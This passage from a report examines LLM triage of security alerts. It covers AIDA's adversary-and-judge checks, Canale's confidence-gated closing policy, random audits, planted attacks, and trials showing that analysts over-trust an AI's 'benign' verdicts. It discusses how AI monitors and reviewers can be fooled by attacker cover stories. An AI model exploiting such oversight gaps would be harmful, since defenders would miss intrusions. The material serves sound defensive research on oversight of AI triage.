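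Other designers leave the prior alone and change what the model must find before it can close an alert. AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built after studying five ways of investigating alerts, works this way. Each investigation has four parts:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches. It then has to commit to a verdict and cite the records that support it.
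2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches. It files each result as records found, nothing found or a failed search.
3. The Adversary, a separate call to the language model, sees the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
4. The Judge, another separate call, gives the final verdict or orders more searches, up to a total of three rounds.

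The Judge may dismiss an alert if the records positively support a benign explanation for the activity, or if the alert's own contents show no sign of attacker tools, reconnaissance or abnormal behaviour. Finding no related threats is not enough. The instructions also treat a missed attack as substantially worse than a needless escalation. They therefore raise the burden of proof for dismissal and give the model a rough idea of how the two errors compare, but they don't include a base rate.

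The table compares AIDA's results with those of the best earlier method, which used the same model and alerts.

| | Attack alerts dismissed | Benign alerts escalated | Cost per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt, the best earlier method | 91 of 225 (40.4%) | 1 of 1,022 | $0.016 |
| AIDA | 7 of 225 (3.1%) | 12 of 1,022 | $0.109 |

AIDA made 84 fewer misses than Direct-Prompt and 11 more false alarms, a trade that would be worthwhile even if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. The extra model calls cost about $116 across all the alerts. Under the bell-curve model, Direct-Prompt would have had to raise about 70 false alarms to catch as many attacks, so AIDA was also better at telling attacks from benign alerts, not only more willing to escalate.

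Tsegai and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, using 300 alerts that included 54 from the attack.

| Parts used, besides the Executor | Attack alerts dismissed, of 54 | Benign alerts escalated, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

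The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other roles mainly removed false alarms. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing an alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed. GPT-4.1 also never used a further round of searches, so the option to send incomplete investigations back had no effect.

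The fall in misses must therefore come from the Strategist's instructions and searches. The Strategist made about 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, and no attack alert reached a verdict without at least one record. But every version of AIDA in the test had the stricter rule for dismissal, so Tsegai and colleagues' results can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

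The instructions also fit the test unusually well. They include a warning that an alert's own contents are often the only evidence of scanning, and 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning. Tsegai and colleagues had tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recorded scenario. Results from a second scenario, with more varied attacks, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of its 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. It missed the other after searching for a web address that appeared only once. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles accepted that as sufficient.

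AIDA's rule may be weaker against attacks that have a plausible benign explanation. Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert about seven successful mail logins to one account within three minutes. The Strategist flagged a possible script, the Adversary countered that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the Judge correctly closed the alert because there were no failed logins or other signs of an attack. But an intruder with the user's password and access to an office computer could produce the same records.

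In the 10,000-alert example, a ticket number could pass as a positive explanation, even if nine of the ten intruders have one. To prevent this, the rule would have to require evidence an intruder could not have written, such as confirmation from the approval system that this job was due on this machine. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding change records and approved maintenance as sources, but did not test this.

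### Canale's fixed policy

Canale's complete pipeline limits the model differently, by restricting in advance which alerts it may close. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more from the detection software. The model reads the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

The limits were part of a larger redesign that also linked signals about the same people, devices and services. In three simulated two-day periods, the detection software caught 127 of 209 attack cases and raised 17.8 false positives a day. The policy sent 102 of the 127 to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on Gemini 4, which reduced the false positives to 5.8 a day without losing any of those cases. It closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks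 still had another alert in the queue.

Losing none of 25 cases is compatible with a true loss rate of about 11%. Canale then ran the same pipeline on three new simulated periods, where it again raised 5.8 false positives a day and caught 57% of attack cases, compared with 61% before. This time Gemini 4 left four attacks with no alert. Assuming it again removed about 54 false positives, as it did over the first three periods, using it on the new periods was worthwhile only if a missed attack was less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

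In the first three periods, the pipeline caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types for which Canale had tuned the detection rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The 67 missed attacks of other types never reached the model, so a better closing rule would not have helped.

The confidence limit also works only if the model's confidence varies. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the small model that gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, the limit let every closure through, and the version with one round of supervised training lost 15 of the 25 cases. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, calibrated on separate alerts. Khanna and colleagues' experience suggests this could fail for a model that writes its reasoning first, unless a separate calibrator judges the answer.

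### Re-examining dismissed alerts

A team can check any of these rules by reviewing a random sample of the alerts it closed. SecurityBrief US, a trade publication, describes a similar safeguard, in which people review low-severity alerts that a system closed automatically. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks the suspicious-looking alerts will rarely pick an attack that has a convincing benign explanation.

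Sampling is much better at detecting large changes than at measuring small rates. Suppose that analysts re-examine 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 explained alerts in a quarter, at a cost of $50,000, and recognise any intrusion they see. If the 9,000 alerts contain one intrusion, the analysts have an 11% chance of finding it. If intruders have learned to copy the explanation and the alerts contain nine intrusions, the chance of finding at least one is 65%. Showing with 95% confidence that the intrusion rate is below the 0.05% threshold would take about 6,000 reviews that find no intrusions. At $50 each, these would cost $300,000, most of what the team saves by closing explained alerts.

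A model could do the 6,000 reviews for about $4,200 at AIDA's price and false-alarm rate. But if it accepts the same cover stories as the triager, it will find few of the triager's mistakes. The reviewing model should at least use different evidence, and people should check some of its results.

Teams will usually want to sample risky classes more heavily, and they can do so without distorting the estimate. If they examine 10% of the closed alerts from one rule and 1% from another, each intrusion found in the first sample counts as ten and each one in the second counts as a hundred.

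How much more heavily to check the risky classes is a separate question. In a 2009 article in the journal *PNAS*, the scientist William Press studied it for security screening, in which officers repeatedly choose whom to check. The same reasoning applies to a team that knows an intruder controls one of its administrator accounts. Let pᵢ be the probability that account i is the stolen one, and qᵢ the chance that each check picks it. If every pick is independent of earlier ones, finding the intruder takes 1/qᵢ checks on average when account i is the stolen one. The overall average is

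Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

If accounts are checked in proportion to suspicion, so that qᵢ = pᵢ, every term in the sum equals 1 and the average is the number of accounts. Choosing accounts uniformly gives the same average. Setting the derivative to zero, with the qᵢ constrained to add up to 1, shows that the sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

Suppose there are 100 accounts, and ten of them are each nine times as likely to be stolen as each of the rest. Checking accounts uniformly or in proportion to their risk takes 100 checks on average to find a stolen one. The square-root rule, which checks each risky account three times as often as each of the others, takes 80.

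The improvement is modest and depends on the team being unable to rely on earlier checks. If an account stayed cleared after one check, working down the list from the most suspicious would take only about 30 checks. The square-root rule suits classes of alerts better than single alerts, because each day brings new alerts in every class and an earlier clean result is little evidence about them. The rule also assumes fixed probabilities, so it doesn't replace the inspection rates needed to deter an intruder who can choose a class.

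### Planted attacks

Random samples contain few intrusions, so teams also plant attacks. SecurityBrief US lists exercises in which testers try specific attack paths to see whether the system detects them. Canale proposes running simulated attacks every night as a regression test. On a new simulated period, every main measure was within three standard deviations of its reference value, so a drop of more than three would suggest that something had changed.

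Tests with planted attacks can be misleading if the attacks resemble ones the team already knows. A nightly test limited to the attack types Canale had tuned the rules for would have shown 88% recall, while recall on the other types was 17%. A useful test set would include both attacks the rule writers had not seen and cover stories written by someone who knows how the triager decides.

The team also needs to exclude the planted cases from its base rate. If testers add 20 planted attacks to the 10 real intrusions in the example and the team counts all 30, the recorded rate triples to 0.3%.

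Planted attacks can also test the reviewers. If the audit sample includes known attacks that the triager marked as benign, the share the reviewers catch indicates how reliable their other results are. If they catch half of the planted attacks, the sample probably contains about twice as many real intrusions as they find.

### Human review of a wrong "benign" verdict

The Russian article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, October 2026) argues for tight limits on an AI system's power to close investigations. It reports that analysts whom an AI system had told an alert was safe missed three times as many attacks as those working without it. The figure appears to come from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a randomised trial at Microsoft that found miss rates of 46% and 17%, a ratio of 2.7.

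Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst saw 25 emails, five of them malicious. One group of 56 saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so for one malicious email per analyst, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation taken from a similar harmless email.

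| How analysts judged emails with a "not malicious" verdict | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly called a harmless email malicious | 14% | 35% |

Wrong "malicious" verdicts had much less effect. Analysts who saw one accepted it 54% of the time, while the control group called the same emails malicious 48% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

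The analysts were reasonable to defer to "not malicious" verdicts in the trial. Bono had told them that these verdicts were 95% correct, which was true of the emails they saw. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Twenty emails had a "not malicious" verdict, of which 19 were harmless and one was malicious. On these, the analysts with the agent would score about 18.5 points on average and the control group about 15.7. Accepting all 20 verdicts without reading the emails would score 19.

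For every 20 of these emails, the agent's verdict prevented about four false alarms and caused 0.29 additional misses. Deferring to the agent therefore led to worse judgements than the control group's if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, as it is for nearly any organisation where a malicious email can lead to an intrusion.

Bono concludes that people should not review the "not malicious" verdicts, because reviewers mostly agree with the agent and the review takes time. Microsoft's product already closes these emails automatically. Yet the analysts caught 54% of the planted mistakes. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, as Bono assumes in a pessimistic scenario, and analysts confirm 88% of those, about 70% of malicious emails are caught. Reviewing the "not malicious" verdicts as well, at the trial's 54% rate, would raise this to about 81%. Whether the extra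 11 points are worth the analysts' time depends on the base rate and the harm a missed email does, so how often analysts agree with the agent isn't enough to decide this. The planted mistakes may also have been more or less convincing than an agent's real ones.

Studies of other tasks suggest that over-reliance on AI is common but varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance among experts doing tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that found over-reliance used online workers with little stake in the answer. Bono's participants were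 experts on a realistic task, though they were paid partly for speed and were not protecting their own employer.

One remedy is to hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but explanations from the AI system could increase it unless they were easy to check. In Bono's trial, the control group, which saw no verdicts, caught 83% of the malicious emails that the other group saw marked "not malicious". It also raised 2.5 times as many false alarms, so hiding the verdict is probably better suited to a small audit sample than to every closed alert.

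Evidence from working security teams is scarce. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an operations centre where analysts and an AI assistant reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the assistant, which had treated a malware sample cited in the alert's reference material as if it were on the machine. The analysts therefore didn't simply accept the assistant's suspicions, but they didn't overturn a "benign" verdict in any of the seven tickets. The assistant may not have drafted any wrong "benign" verdicts, or the analysts may have missed them. The team could plant some to test whether analysts catch them.
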